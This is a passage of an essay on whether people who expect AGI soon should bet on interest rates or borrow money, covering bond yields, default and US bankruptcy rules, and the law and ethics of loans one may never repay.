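The response of yields to AI news is also unclear. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) puts the effect that Andrews and Farboodi found at 1.5 percentage points, meaning that long-term yields ended up that much lower than they would have been without the model releases of 2023 and 2024. The paper finds that yields rose by about a tenth of a point around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When open and closed models are both included, the total effect is much smaller and hard to distinguish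 from zero. If yields do fall when a leading lab releases an impressive model, someone who shorts bonds because she expects AGI will tend to lose money on the days when the news seems to confirm her view.

A loss wouldn't prove her timeline wrong either, because yields might fall in a recession, or because worried workers were saving more, even if AGI were only two years away.

### Yudkowsky's objection

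Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a comment on the 2023 essay that the trade can't work for people who expect AI to kill everyone. Investors usually move prices ahead of an event because they expect to be paid once everybody agrees it has happened. A trader who foresaw the pandemic could buy in January 2020 and collect in March. Nobody could collect after extinction, so the trader would be paid only if most of the market came to believe in the catastrophe years before it happened, and people rarely agree about what will happen in two to four years.

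Yudkowsky argues that a professional who expected AI to kill everyone would also have little reason to bet on it. If she were right, she would die without being paid, and if she were wrong, she would be embarrassed and lose her job. He therefore thinks low interest rates show only that traders don't expect everyone else to start believing in such a catastrophe soon.

He also doubted that anyone can predict what real interest rates will do in strange circumstances. The pandemic supports his view. The 30-year real yield fell from 0.43% in January 2020 to −0.35% in August. Even people who had known that a pandemic was coming would have struggled to forecast rates through the panic, the central bank's response and the later inflation.

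An essay written in reply to Chow and colleagues extends the objection to abundance. If a machine paid its owner $100 the day after AGI made money worthless, nobody would want to own it on the last day, so nobody would buy it the day before to resell, and so on back to the present. Shrewd investors who expect AGI would therefore spend more instead of betting on it. But even billionaires can't spend enough to move interest rates in a world with some $500 trillion of assets, and the essay estimates that tens of millions of people would have to cut their saving before rates moved. They would have to do so early enough for an investor who bet on higher rates to enjoy her profits, and they would have to conclude that savings matter less after AGI. Many might instead save more for fear of losing their jobs.

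The three economists replied that this would rule out betting against any wrong price, since such bets always depend on other people changing their minds. This doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because with most wrong prices an event such as a bankruptcy or bad results eventually forces people to change their minds, and with sudden extinction nothing does.

In their essay, Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the market might never correct if AI killed everyone overnight. The better argument for the trade is that refusing it for this reason requires believing both that a takeover will be very sudden and that investors will notice nothing beforehand. One reader thought it at least as likely that growth and danger would increase together for some time first. Companies would then compete for money to build more AI, and interest rates could rise even if no investor expected doom. Someone who expects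 this has a reasonable case for the trade, though shares might still be a better investment.

### Borrowing before lenders agree

None of this affects the case for an ordinary loan, which doesn't depend on interest rates rising. Yudkowsky agrees that someone who knew the world would end in 2030 shouldn't bother saving for retirement. He objects only to the idea that she could profit in the markets from knowing it.

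But Yudkowsky points out that the loan depends on the lender not sharing the borrower's belief that the world is ending. If everyone knew it was, people would rush to take out large loans due later, and lenders might stop lending. The supply of loans and the demand for productive investment could both collapse, and he isn't sure that interest rates would rise.

For Nora, this is a reason not to count on borrowing later, when the evidence for AGI is stronger, because her bank may have seen the same evidence by then. Arranging a line of credit now and leaving it unused wouldn't fully protect her, because banks can withdraw credit lines, as many did with home-equity lines in 2008. She can rely only on money she has already borrowed, and she needs a fixed rate to protect her if the lender later comes to share her view.

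## What happens if AGI does not arrive in time: repayment, default and bankruptcy

Suppose Nora borrows the bank's $50,000 at a fixed rate and spends it in 2027, but AGI doesn't arrive. If she keeps her job, she is only poorer for a while. Her payments of $1,014 a month take 17% of the $70,000 a year she would otherwise live on, leaving her about $57,800. By December 2031 she has repaid the loan, at a total of $60,800 including interest.

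She is in much more trouble if she loses her job before she has repaid the loan. Say this happens in June 2029, when she has paid thirty instalments and still owes $27,500. She cuts her spending to $35,000 a year and covers both that and the loan payments from her $60,000 fund, which lasts about fifteen months. In October 2030 she misses a payment for the first time, with no savings, no salary and $14,400 still to repay.

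### From a missed payment to a court order

The bank charges a late fee and starts writing and calling her. Once she is thirty days late, it can report her to the credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's debts, and the missed payment stays on her record for seven years. After about 120 days the bank writes the loan off as a loss in its own accounts. Nora still owes the money, and the bank may sue her or sell the debt to a collection company that will. If she doesn't respond to the lawsuit, she loses it automatically.

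The winning creditor can then ask the court to seize money in Nora's accounts or to order her employer to withhold part of her pay (wage garnishment). Dobbie and Song (2014) set out the federal limits in *Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes*. A creditor can take up to 25% of her after-tax pay, but must leave her at least 30 times the hourly minimum wage each week. If Nora finds a job that pays $35,000 a year after tax, she could lose about $730 a month for about 20 months. On her old salary, she could lose about $1,460 a month, well over the instalment she had stopped paying. A few states, including Texas, don't allow garnishment for ordinary consumer debts.

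Secured lenders can act sooner. In many states a car lender may repossess the car without going to court after one missed payment. A mortgage lender must usually wait until the borrower is more than 120 days behind before starting foreclosure, the legal process of taking and selling the house. If the sale doesn't cover the debt, the borrower may owe the difference.

### Chapter 7: giving up assets

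Nora can stop all this by filing for bankruptcy. US courts received 608,511 bankruptcy cases in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts, down from nearly 1.6 million in 2010. Filings are rising again, and increased 11.4% in the year to September (U.S. Courts, *Bankruptcy Filings Increase 11.4 Percent*, 2026). About 63% of the cases in the year to June were filed under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code, and most of the rest under Chapter 13 (U.S. Courts, *Report F-5A*).

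In Chapter 7, a court-appointed trustee sells whatever the debtor owns above certain limits and divides the money among her creditors. The court then discharges, or permanently cancels, most of her remaining debts.

Nora must qualify first. The court compares her average income over the previous six months with the median for a household of her size in her state. If hers is lower, she passes. If it is higher, she faces a means test, which subtracts permitted living costs and payments on secured debts from her income. With a debt the size of hers, the court presumes that she is abusing the system if she has more than about $171 a month left over. She can still argue that special circumstances justify higher expenses.

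Nora would probably have failed this test on $90,000 a year. By October 2030 she has had no salary for more than a year, so she passes easily.

The next table shows what she could keep under the federal limits in the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Adjustment of Certain Dollar Amounts Applicable to Bankruptcy Cases* (2025). The limits apply to her equity in the property and double for a married couple who file together, according to NCLC, a consumer law centre.

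| Property | Federal limit |
|---|---|
| Home | $31,575 |
| One vehicle | $5,025 |
| Household goods | $16,850 in total, $800 per item |
| Jewellery | $2,125 |
| Tools for work | $3,175 |
| Anything else | $1,675, plus up to $15,800 of any unused home allowance |
| Individual retirement accounts | $1,711,975 |

Many states make residents use the state's own list of property they can keep in bankruptcy, instead of the federal list. Texas and Florida protect a home of almost any value, but federal law caps the protection at $214,000 for equity that the owner acquired in roughly the forty months before filing.

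As a renter, Nora could protect only $17,475 of an ordinary share fund. If she had filed in June 2029, with $60,000 in the fund and a debt of $27,500, the trustee would have sold enough shares to pay the bank in full. Chapter 7 is useful to her only once most of her savings are gone. If she had kept the $60,000 in a retirement account, the trustee couldn't have taken it.

The procedure is fairly quick. Before filing, she has to take a credit counselling session. She then files a list of her debts, property, income and expenses with the court, and from that moment her creditors must stop suing her, garnishing her wages and calling her. She answers the trustee's questions under oath at a meeting that creditors may attend. If nobody objects, the court cancels her debts about four months after she filed, according to U.S. Courts' *Discharge in Bankruptcy*. The court fee is $338, and Upsolve's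 *Bankruptcy Basics* puts the total at around $400 without a lawyer and $3,000 or more with one.

So Nora pays perhaps $3,000 to get rid of $14,400 of debt, provided the bank doesn't persuade the court that she obtained the loan by fraud. The bankruptcy stays on her credit record for ten years, as Justia's *Chapter 7 Bankruptcy Basic Legal Information* explains, and she can't get another Chapter 7 discharge in a case filed within eight years of this one. Her employer may not fire her merely because she went bankrupt, but several appeals courts have ruled that private companies may refuse to hire someone because of a bankruptcy.

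Some debts survive bankruptcy, including child support, recent income tax and most student loans. A mortgage lender keeps its right to the house, but the borrower owes nothing beyond it. Wimmer's *What Debts Are Not Discharged in Bankruptcy?* explains that to cancel a student loan, a borrower must prove that repaying it would cause undue hardship and that she has tried in good faith to pay. If she defaults on a federal student loan, the government can take up to 15% of her pay without suing her. Federal student loans looked attractive to Nora because she could delay repaying them, but they are among the hardest debts to escape if AGI is late. Income-based repayment plans still lower the instalments when a borrower loses her salary.

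### Chapter 13: giving up income

Chapter 13 is for people with a regular income who want to keep their property, or who earn too much for Chapter 7. U.S. Courts' *Chapter 13* lists the current debt limits as $526,700 unsecured and $1,580,125 secured. The debtor proposes a plan to pay creditors everything she can spare for three years, or usually five if her income is above the state median. If she completes the plan, the court cancels most of the remaining debt.

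Suppose someone owes $80,000 on cards and personal loans and has $400 a month left after reasonable living costs. Under a five-year Chapter 13 plan, she would pay $24,000 and the court would cancel about $56,000. Her creditors must receive at least as much as they would have in Chapter 7, so a person with large savings may have to repay everything. A homeowner can use the plan to catch up on missed mortgage payments and stop a foreclosure, if she also makes each new payment on time.

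A five-year Chapter 13 repayment plan is a big commitment for someone who expects AI to take her job. Among the filers Dobbie and Song studied, 98.4% of Chapter 7 cases ended in a discharge, compared with only 48.8% of Chapter 13 cases. A person who drops out of the plan usually still owes whatever she hasn't paid. If she can't finish because of illness or another event beyond her control, the court may grant a hardship discharge.

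England has no such division between chapters. Most people leave bankruptcy there after twelve months, and a high earner can apply without passing a means test. But if Nora had income to spare, she might have to hand over part of it for three years, whereas after a Chapter 7 case in the US she would keep all her later wages. English law also protects homes much less than Texan law does. People with debts of up to £50,000 and hardly any assets or spare income can use a cheaper procedure, the debt relief order, which cancels most debts after a year. Neither procedure cancels government student loans, though a graduate without a salary normally has nothing to repay.

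### What default costs and what protection is worth

People who have gone bankrupt earn less, save less and find it harder to borrow than people who haven't. But most of them were already in difficulty beforehand, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference bankruptcy caused. In Dobbie and Song's data, filers' earnings started falling two or three years before they filed.

Dobbie and Song avoided this problem by using the fact that many US bankruptcy courts assign cases to judges at random. Some judges dismiss more Chapter 13 cases than others, so two people in the same situation can get different results by chance. They matched 500,000 filings to tax and foreclosure records, and compared people assigned to lenient judges with people assigned to strict ones.

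In the five years after filing, protection under Chapter 13 raised a person's earnings by $5,562 a year, or 25%. It made them 6.8 percentage points more likely to have a job, 19.1 points less likely to lose a home to foreclosure, and 1.2 points less likely to die. For people aged 25 to 40, it raised earnings by $7,833 a year.

These differences arose mainly because filers whom judges turned away did badly. Those who got protection earned about as much afterwards as before. Dobbie and Song think garnishment is part of the reason, since it makes working less worthwhile, and the effect was larger where creditors could take more. People also move or change jobs to avoid collectors. Filers with protection were 24.6 percentage points more likely to stay in the job they had when they filed.

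The estimates apply to borderline Chapter 13 cases, where judges might disagree, and to people who had earned about $22,000 a year on average. Almost every Chapter 7 case succeeds, so Dobbie and Song couldn't compare judges and followed filers' earnings over time instead, which is weaker evidence. In that comparison, Chapter 7 filers who got protection earned $1,639 to $1,936 a year more than those who didn't, and were no less likely to die.

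This suggests that the expensive mistake for Nora would be to spend years in default without either paying or filing for bankruptcy. The study doesn't show that borrowing and going bankrupt is better than never borrowing, because everyone in it was already in debt.

### Bankruptcy as insurance

Economists often describe bankruptcy as a form of insurance, because a borrower who does well repays in full, while one who suffers a disaster loses only what the court can take. Dobbie and Song cite an estimate that American households receive more through bankruptcy than through all state unemployment insurance programmes combined.

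Borrowers who repay cover the losses from bankruptcies through higher interest rates. If a lender needs to earn 6% on one-year loans, and 3 in 100 borrowers go bankrupt and repay nothing, it must charge all borrowers about 9.3%.

Bankruptcy protects Nora reasonably well against losing her job to AI, because a person with no income qualifies for Chapter 7 and keeps whatever she earns later. But she has to use up most of her savings before it clears her debts. Someone with the same salary and no savings would have much less to lose from the same loan.

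### Nora's expected gain once default is possible

The earlier estimate of a $9,100 gain assumed that Nora could always pay. Suppose instead that, if AGI hasn't arrived by December 2031, she has a 25% chance of having defaulted by then. That is high for someone with her salary, but AI might have taken her job.

The cost of default is very uncertain, so the table uses two amounts. The lower is $30,000, roughly five years of the $5,562 loss in earnings plus a lawyer's fee. The higher is $110,000, about what Nora would lose if her pay fell by the same 25% for five years. Both are added to the full cost of the loan, which assumes she gets no protection in default. If she went through Chapter 7 quickly and soon found work, the cost might be close to zero. As before, repayments due after AGI arrives cost her nothing, and all amounts are in today's money.

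| Chance of AGI by December 2031 | Expected gain, no default | With a $30,000 default cost | With a $110,000 default cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$700 | −$6,700 | −$22,700 |
| 50% | $9,100 | $5,400 | −$4,600 |
| 80% | $21,800 | $20,300 | $16,300 |
| Gain is zero at | 22% | 37% | 57% |

The loan is worth taking in every column at 80% and in none at 20%. At Nora's 50%, it is worth taking if default would cost her $30,000 but not if it would cost her $110,000. With a 25% chance of default, the loan is worthwhile for her only if default would cost less than about $73,000.

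The table makes the loan look better than it is because it counts a dollar lost in default the same as any other dollar, even though she would be unemployed and have no savings when she lost it. If those dollars counted double, the $30,000 default would hurt her as much as a $60,000 one, and she would need to be about 47% confident to break even.

### Right about AGI but three years early

Nora could also be right that AGI is coming but wrong about when. Suppose AGI can't arrive before December 2029, and after that has a 13% chance of arriving each year, the rate she had expected from the start. The chance that it arrives by December 2031 then falls from 50% to 24%. The next table shows the effect on three ways of borrowing $50,000, assuming that she never defaults.

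| Loan | Expected gain on her dates | Expected gain if AGI is three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year bank loan at 8%, paid in instalments | $9,100 | −$3,700 |
| Five-year loan at 8%, all due at the end | $18,300 | $2,000 |
| 30-year mortgage at 7.21% | $26,100 | $16,500 |

The delay turns the bank loan into a loss because she makes 36 of the 60 payments before AGI is possible. With the $30,000 default cost included, the loss grows to about $9,400. The mortgage is still worthwhile despite the same delay because she still owes nearly all of it in 2029. She would regret it only if the delay were much longer or she lost her salary.

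If AGI arrives later than she expected, she can also miss part of the gains. In the example where she lost her job, she sold about $15,200 of her fund to pay fifteen instalments. If share prices had stayed flat until AGI tripled them in 2034, those shares would have been worth $45,600. An investor who had bought shares on margin could miss even more of the gains, since a margin call might have forced her to sell everything years earlier.

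## Is it honest to take on debt one expects never to repay?

A borrower can expect never to repay a loan and still mean to keep her promise. Nora thinks AGI will probably spare her some of her payments, but she will make them if it doesn't. To see what makes such borrowing honest or dishonest, suppose she has two friends, Ines and Petra, with the same AGI timelines, salary and savings. In December 2026, each of them takes the bank's $50,000 loan, as Nora does, and gives the money to an AI safety charity.

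Nora keeps her job and her $60,000 fund. If the world goes on, she will pay every instalment, and she has the money to do it.

Ines would also like to repay. But she gives her own $60,000 to the charity as well, and she decided before signing to leave her job at the end of 2027 and volunteer. By then she will have made twelve payments and will still owe about $41,500, with no salary or savings. She has arranged her life so that the bank will lose money unless AGI arrives.

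Petra keeps her salary and savings and could easily repay. She plans to make six payments, to avoid looking suspicious, and then stop.

Nora has a financial incentive to become more like Ines. If AGI is certain to make repayment costless when it arrives, Nora's expected gain on the loan is about $9,100. Ines's is about $39,000 before subtracting what default will cost her, because she makes at most a fifth of the payments. Oliver Habryka's objection that a borrower can't spend the money without losing the means to repay it applies directly to Ines.

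### "Fraud is bad"

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo encouraged readers to ask people with extreme views on AI risk whether they were taking out loans to donate more. He thought such loans made sense for anyone who didn't expect to pay the interest in full because of a high risk of extinction. One commenter replied that "fraud is bad."

Another, called Jason, disagreed, saying Grilo hadn't suggested that anyone take out a loan they didn't intend to repay, or couldn't, if the world survived. Jason argued that every contract has an implied term cancelling future obligations if humanity goes extinct, so there is no shame in leaving a debt unpaid for that reason. His argument defends Nora, and he worded it carefully enough to exclude Ines and Petra.

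A third commenter, Rebecca, had thought Grilo was suggesting what Jason said he wasn't. Grilo replied that he hadn't had anything particular in mind about what the borrowers would do if there were no extinction. He thought people should generally repay their loans. But he is a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much happiness and suffering they cause, and he doesn't give contracts "astronomical weight", so he thinks not repaying a loan is fine if the benefits are large enough.

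Grilo's answer is about breaking a contract, but the accusation of fraud was about how someone enters one. If Nora borrows in good faith and in 2029 decides to spend the money on a relative's operation instead, she breaks her promise, but she didn't lie to get the loan. Petra lied when she signed. In the same exchange, Grilo defined fraud as getting money by deceiving people, and Petra's plan fits that definition however much good her donation does.

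Greg Colbourn, who owes Grilo €20,000 if people are still around in 2028, wrote that even if doom were more than 90% likely, he would reject the idea of spending everything and dealing with his reputation later.

### What counts as fraud in law

A broken promise isn't fraud in itself. In most US states, a lender who alleges promissory fraud must show that the borrower didn't intend to perform when she made the promise, that she made it to get the money, and that the lender relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. An English judge, Lord Justice Bowen, explained in 1885 that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion, so a person can lie about it. In that case, a company's directors had told investors that it needed a loan to improve its buildings, when it needed the money to pay its debts.

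The bank can show that Petra committed fraud if it can prove what she intended. Missed payments don't prove intent, since people who lose their jobs miss payments too. The bank would look for messages to friends, or for evidence that she asked a bankruptcy lawyer for advice before applying. A blog post saying "I never expect to repay this" would be ambiguous evidence, because Nora could honestly write the same sentence.

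Ines's case is harder, and the legal authorities differ. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, accepts a borrower's certainty that she won't have the money as evidence that she didn't intend to pay. But in 1996 a federal appeals court ruled for a gambler named Anastas, who had run up credit card debts he couldn't repay. The court held that by using the card he had represented that he intended to repay, not that he was able to. Anastas had hoped to win, whereas Ines chose to give up her salary and can't point to any hope of having money in a world without AGI, so a judge might well doubt that she ever intended to repay.

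Under section 523(a)(2) of the Bankruptcy Code, a court won't cancel a debt that the borrower obtained by false pretences, a false representation or actual fraud. A separate rule covers false statements about the borrower's finances, which prevent cancellation only if they were in writing and materially false, the borrower meant to deceive, and the lender reasonably relied on them. If Petra falsely claims to have $200,000 in savings, the bank can use that lie to stop the court from cancelling her debt only if she made the claim in writing, such as on the loan form, and not just in conversation with the loan officer.

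For some debts that people run up just before filing, the court presumes fraud unless the borrower shows otherwise. Since April 2025 the presumption has applied to

- more than $900 of luxury goods or services bought on credit from one lender in the 90 days before filing
- more than $1,250 of cash advances from credit cards or similar credit lines in the 70 days before filing.

These amounts will next change with inflation in April 2028. The cash-advance rule doesn't cover an ordinary five-year loan. A debt outside the presumption can still be fraudulent, but the lender has to prove it. Lenders usually have to bring the claim within 60 days of the first date set for the creditors' meeting. If a lender sues over a consumer debt without good reason and loses, it may have to pay the borrower's legal fees.

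If the bank wins, Petra still owes the money after Chapter 7, and a Chapter 13 plan won't cancel whatever part of it remains unpaid. Her plan is poor in any case. On her salary she would probably fail the Chapter 7 means test, and the bank could take more from her wages each month than the instalment she refused to pay. To profit from default, she would first have to get rid of her income and savings, as Ines did.

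The charity may also have to return some of the money. A bankruptcy trustee can recover gifts made in the two years before filing if the giver was insolvent or became insolvent because of the gift. Ines gave away everything she had while owing $50,000. An exception protects charitable gifts of up to 15% of a year's gross income, but for her that is only $13,500, and it doesn't protect gifts meant to cheat creditors. Her gift may therefore have left the charity with a lawsuit and a budget shortfall instead of helping AI safety.

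### Lies on the application

Nora would commit a crime if she knowingly lied on her loan application to influence the bank's decision, even if she intended to repay the loan and did. Under federal law, this is punishable by up to 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that prosecutors don't have to show that the false statement was important to the decision. For example, Nora would break this law if the form asked what the loan was for and she wrote "home improvement" because "donation" sounds odd.

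O'Reilly's *Credit and Lending Fraud* notes that some people who borrow under false pretences believe they will repay and don't necessarily see themselves as criminals. For some, it is the only fraud they ever commit. Someone sure that money is about to become worthless could easily fall into this group, since a small lie on a form seems harmless if everyone will soon be dead or rich.

In 2025 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the statute covers false statements but not true ones that mislead. Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. When he later disputed the balance, he said he had borrowed $110,000, which was the amount of the first loan, and left out the other two. Other fraud laws may still apply to half-truths, so the ruling is no reason to give misleading answers on a loan form.

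Ines has the most trouble with the application. She can truthfully report her current salary, but if the form asks whether she expects her income to change, she has to disclose that she plans to quit. Applicants for a US mortgage must also correct the form if their circumstances change before the loan closes.

### Does the bank have a right to know what she believes?

Standard loan applications don't include a question about when AGI will arrive, and Nora has no general duty to volunteer her view. In 1815 a New Orleans merchant named Organ learned before the public did that the war between Britain and the United States was over, and bought a large quantity of tobacco, whose price then rose by 30% to 50%. Two years later the Supreme Court held that a buyer doesn't have to share such news if the seller could have found it out equally well, though neither side may do or say anything to mislead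 the other. Nora's silence is easier to defend than Organ's, because he knew a fact that would change the price within hours, while she has only an opinion about the future, based on forecasts that her bank can read for free.

Banks keep their own opinions from borrowers too. In 2010 a California court ruled on borrowers who had taken loans of $417,000 on an income of about $50,000. It held that when the lender told them they qualified, this didn't mean they could afford the payments, and that the lender had no duty to tell them they couldn't. Massachusetts's highest court had been stricter with lenders in 2008, finding that loans people plainly couldn't afford might break the state's consumer protection law. So lenders may sometimes have to do more for borrowers than stay silent, but partly because they are experts dealing with the public. It is hard to argue that a borrower has a duty to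 tell her bank what she expects from AI.

Still, the bank would want to know, because it can't otherwise tell Nora from Petra. If Nora told the loan officer everything, he might turn her down. She therefore benefits from staying silent, which is a fair reason for discomfort.

Yet lenders would also like to know whether a borrower's marriage is failing or she plans to change careers, and few people think she must tell them. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by religion, so a bank couldn't refuse one of Harold Camping's followers merely for believing that Judgment Day was coming, though it could refuse him for planning not to repay.

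The belief in extinction is also less relevant to the bank than it seems, because if everyone dies, the bank loses every loan it has made, whatever its borrowers believed. Nora's belief that AI may take her job before 2031 is much more relevant, because in that future the bank still exists and she may be unable to pay. If a loan officer asks whether her job is secure, she shouldn't assure him that it is. A borrower owes the bank an honest account of her finances and plans. Ines should therefore tell the bank that she plans to resign, but she needn't mention the AI forecasts that led her to that decision.

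### Kant's borrower

Immanuel Kant discussed almost the same case in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A man needs money and knows he won't be able to repay it, but nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a definite date. Kant asks what would happen if everyone in need followed the man's rule and made promises they didn't mean to keep. Nobody would believe such promises, and lenders would laugh at them. The rule would destroy the practice he needs to get the money. Kant concludes that the man can't consistently want everyone to follow the rule, so it is wrong for him to follow it himself.

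Petra's rule fails this test immediately, and so does Ines's, despite her good intentions. Kant's man makes a promise he knows he can't keep, rather than planning to default on a debt he could pay, and Ines is in the same position. She doesn't expect to repay the bank if AGI arrives, and she won't be able to if it doesn't.

Nora's rule is to borrow when the terms look good, repay if the debt comes due, and keep enough money to do so. If everybody followed it, lenders would keep lending, because every borrower who was still alive would pay. If everyone also shared her timelines, interest rates would be far higher, but lenders would still have no reason to doubt her promise to repay.

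Kant's second argument is that the man is using the lender, who can't possibly agree to the plan because it works only if he doesn't understand it. A loan officer who understood Petra's plan would refuse to take part. One who understood Nora's might think her strange, but he could agree to it without giving up any of the bank's rights under the contract.

Kant's distinction between withholding part of the truth and saying something false is one reply to the objection that Nora is still hiding something. In a 1792 letter to Maria von Herbert, he treated a lack of openness as a limitation of human nature, and insincerity as a corruption of character. By that standard, Nora can keep her opinions about AI to herself, provided that everything she tells the bank is true.

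### What the bank was led to expect

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that breaking a promise is wrong because of what one person does to another's expectations. His account doesn't depend on what would happen if everyone broke their promises. On his view, Nora must repay the bank if she deliberately leads it to expect repayment, knows it wants assurance, aims to provide that assurance, and both sides understand all this, unless the bank releases her or she has some special justification. Warning the bank later or compensating it isn't enough, because the bank wanted to be able to count on the money.

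Scanlon also sets out duties that apply even when nobody has made a promise, and these distinguish Ines from Petra better than Kant does. Petra breaks the duty not to manipulate people by deliberately giving them false expectations about what one will do. Ines breaks a different duty, which is to take due care not to lead people into reasonable but false expectations when they could lose a lot by relying on them. She knew the bank would expect sixty payments and had good reason to know it might get only twelve, though she didn't set out to deceive it.

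Nora leads the bank to expect, correctly, that she will repay the loan if she is alive and the bank still exists. The bank doesn't rely on her believing that the world will last.

Due care requires more of her than of a colleague who has never thought about AI, though, because she thinks AI could well take her job before the loan is repaid and so has a reason to keep savings for that case. Her fund covers the $27,500 she would owe in June 2029, but only if she doesn't also have to live on it. If she were careful, Nora would borrow less than $50,000, or at least tell the bank as soon as her job looked insecure, when it might still lower her payments.

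Petra might say that trying to prevent human extinction is as special a justification as anyone could have. Under Scanlon's theory, that might justify deceiving a lender in a single desperate emergency. But Scanlon asks whether people could reasonably reject a general principle, and Petra's principle would let anyone deceive a lender whenever they sincerely believed their cause was urgent enough. Lenders could reasonably reject that principle because it would leave them unprotected against people who are sincere but mistaken.

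### Counting the losses

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, has no fundamental objection to breaking promises. Grilo, for example, told another commenter that he would still endorse his form of utilitarianism even if it recommended what the commenter called "supervillain type stuff", though he knew of no villainous action that it recommends in practice. A consequentialist would therefore judge Petra's default by whether its results are good enough.

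Nora made the same donation as Petra and repaid her loan, so Petra's default adds only the money she keeps by not paying, which is about $54,700 once she has made six payments. If she spends that money on herself, Grilo's argument doesn't support defaulting. If she gives it to the charity as well, and it does three times as much good there as it would at the bank, she seems to have a case for defaulting. The case can even look strong, because she still thinks disaster may be a few months away when each instalment falls due.

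Other borrowers also bear the losses, because lenders cover expected defaults by charging everyone more. In the earlier example of one-year loans, one more planned defaulter per hundred borrowers would raise the rate from 9.3% to about 10.4%, so each honest borrower with a $10,000 loan would pay roughly $114 more a year. Some of those borrowers have far less money than Petra. Lenders might also stop lending to people who seem similar to her, including Nora.

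A guarantor can suffer much more. If Petra's father co-signed the loan, the bank can demand all the remaining debt from him, and her bankruptcy wouldn't normally release him. He may lose his retirement savings if she was wrong about AI, even if her prediction was only a few years early. Family members who signed nothing can also be harmed if a court takes part of the pay Petra was supporting them with, or if they have to house her.

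Ines costs the bank about as much as Petra does, and her regret doesn't reduce the loss, so a consequentialist has little reason to treat her more gently. Nora is honest, but she can do harm too, so keeping one's promise to a lender doesn't settle whether one should have borrowed. If she has children and spends their safety margin on a donation, repaying the loan in full may hurt them more than default would have hurt the bank.

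*Don't let people buy credit with borrowed funds* describes a more dangerous pattern: people use other people's resources to look trustworthy, borrow still more, and bet it all. They keep the winnings if the bet succeeds and leave the losses to their lenders if it fails. Petra could do this on a small scale by paying her first six instalments out of the loan itself, then using that repayment record to get a second loan. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had promised to give most of his fortune to effective altruist causes, did something similar on a far larger scale. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for defrauding people including customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Charities that had counted on his money lost it, and some had to return grants.

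People who break a promise for a good cause are usually the only ones judging how good the cause is. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo writes that 78% of his past donations went to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but that he had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. Colbourn thinks AI safety is more urgent. If each could keep the other's money whenever he thought his own cause was important enough, they could not have made the bet.

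Grilo considered whether Colbourn might withhold the €20,000 to reduce AI risk further. He thought this unlikely because he expected the world to look about as risky in 2028 as it had in 2024, so Colbourn wouldn't be much more worried. This isn't very reassuring, since Colbourn was already worried enough in 2024 to agree to pay 21% interest. Colbourn's refusal to default even at 90% is much better security because it doesn't depend on a fresh calculation in 2028. A consequentialist who wants people to lend to her therefore has a good reason to sincerely adopt a firm rule of repaying.

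### "We only disagree about the future"

Someone who borrows because she expects AGI soon can reply that she and the bank have different forecasts, as in any bet. The bank thinks it will probably be repaid, and she thinks it may not be. People also borrow because they expect high inflation or rising house prices, and they aren't generally considered dishonest.

This holds for Nora. If asked separately, she and the bank would both say that, without AGI, she will have repaid the loan by December 2031. They disagree only about how likely AGI is by then.

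Petra and the bank would disagree about whether she will repay the loan, and she would be right because she has already decided not to. She is like a boxer who bets against himself and then loses on purpose. Ines doesn't intend to default, but she has stopped preparing to repay and hasn't told her lenders.

Merchants in ancient Athens used loans that lapsed in a disaster, much as Jason thinks all contracts do. They repaid only if the ship arrived safely, and the lender charged a high rate for taking that risk, so a borrower who privately expected storms cheated nobody. But a speech by Demosthenes describes two men, Hegestratus and Zenothemis, who took out such loans, sent the money home and then tried to avoid repaying by cutting a hole in the ship's hull.

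Even Nora's loan is only partly like a bet. Grilo knew what Colbourn believed, argued with him about it and allowed for default in deciding whether to accept, whereas Nora's bank doesn't know that it has taken the other side of a bet on AGI. This doesn't make her loan dishonest, but it means she can't defend careless borrowing by claiming that the bank accepted the risk. The bank accepted the ordinary risk that a salaried customer might lose her job, not the risk that she would resign because she thought the world was ending.

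Nora also can't use her forecast to get out of the debt if AGI arrives and the bank survives. Courts sometimes excuse people from a contract when an unexpected event destroys its purpose. *Stable Agreements*, a study of how to write long-term contracts that can survive radical changes from advanced AI, gives the example of a business that rented a neon sign for years, only for wartime lighting restrictions to make it useless. The business would have made a different deal if it had foreseen the restrictions, whereas Nora foresaw AGI and borrowed because of it. The Supreme Court of California has held that this defence fails if the event was reasonably foreseeable, and that the person who wants to be excused must prove it wasn't. If AGI made Nora's salary worthless in 2030 and her bank still demanded repayment, her own forecasts would be the best evidence against her.
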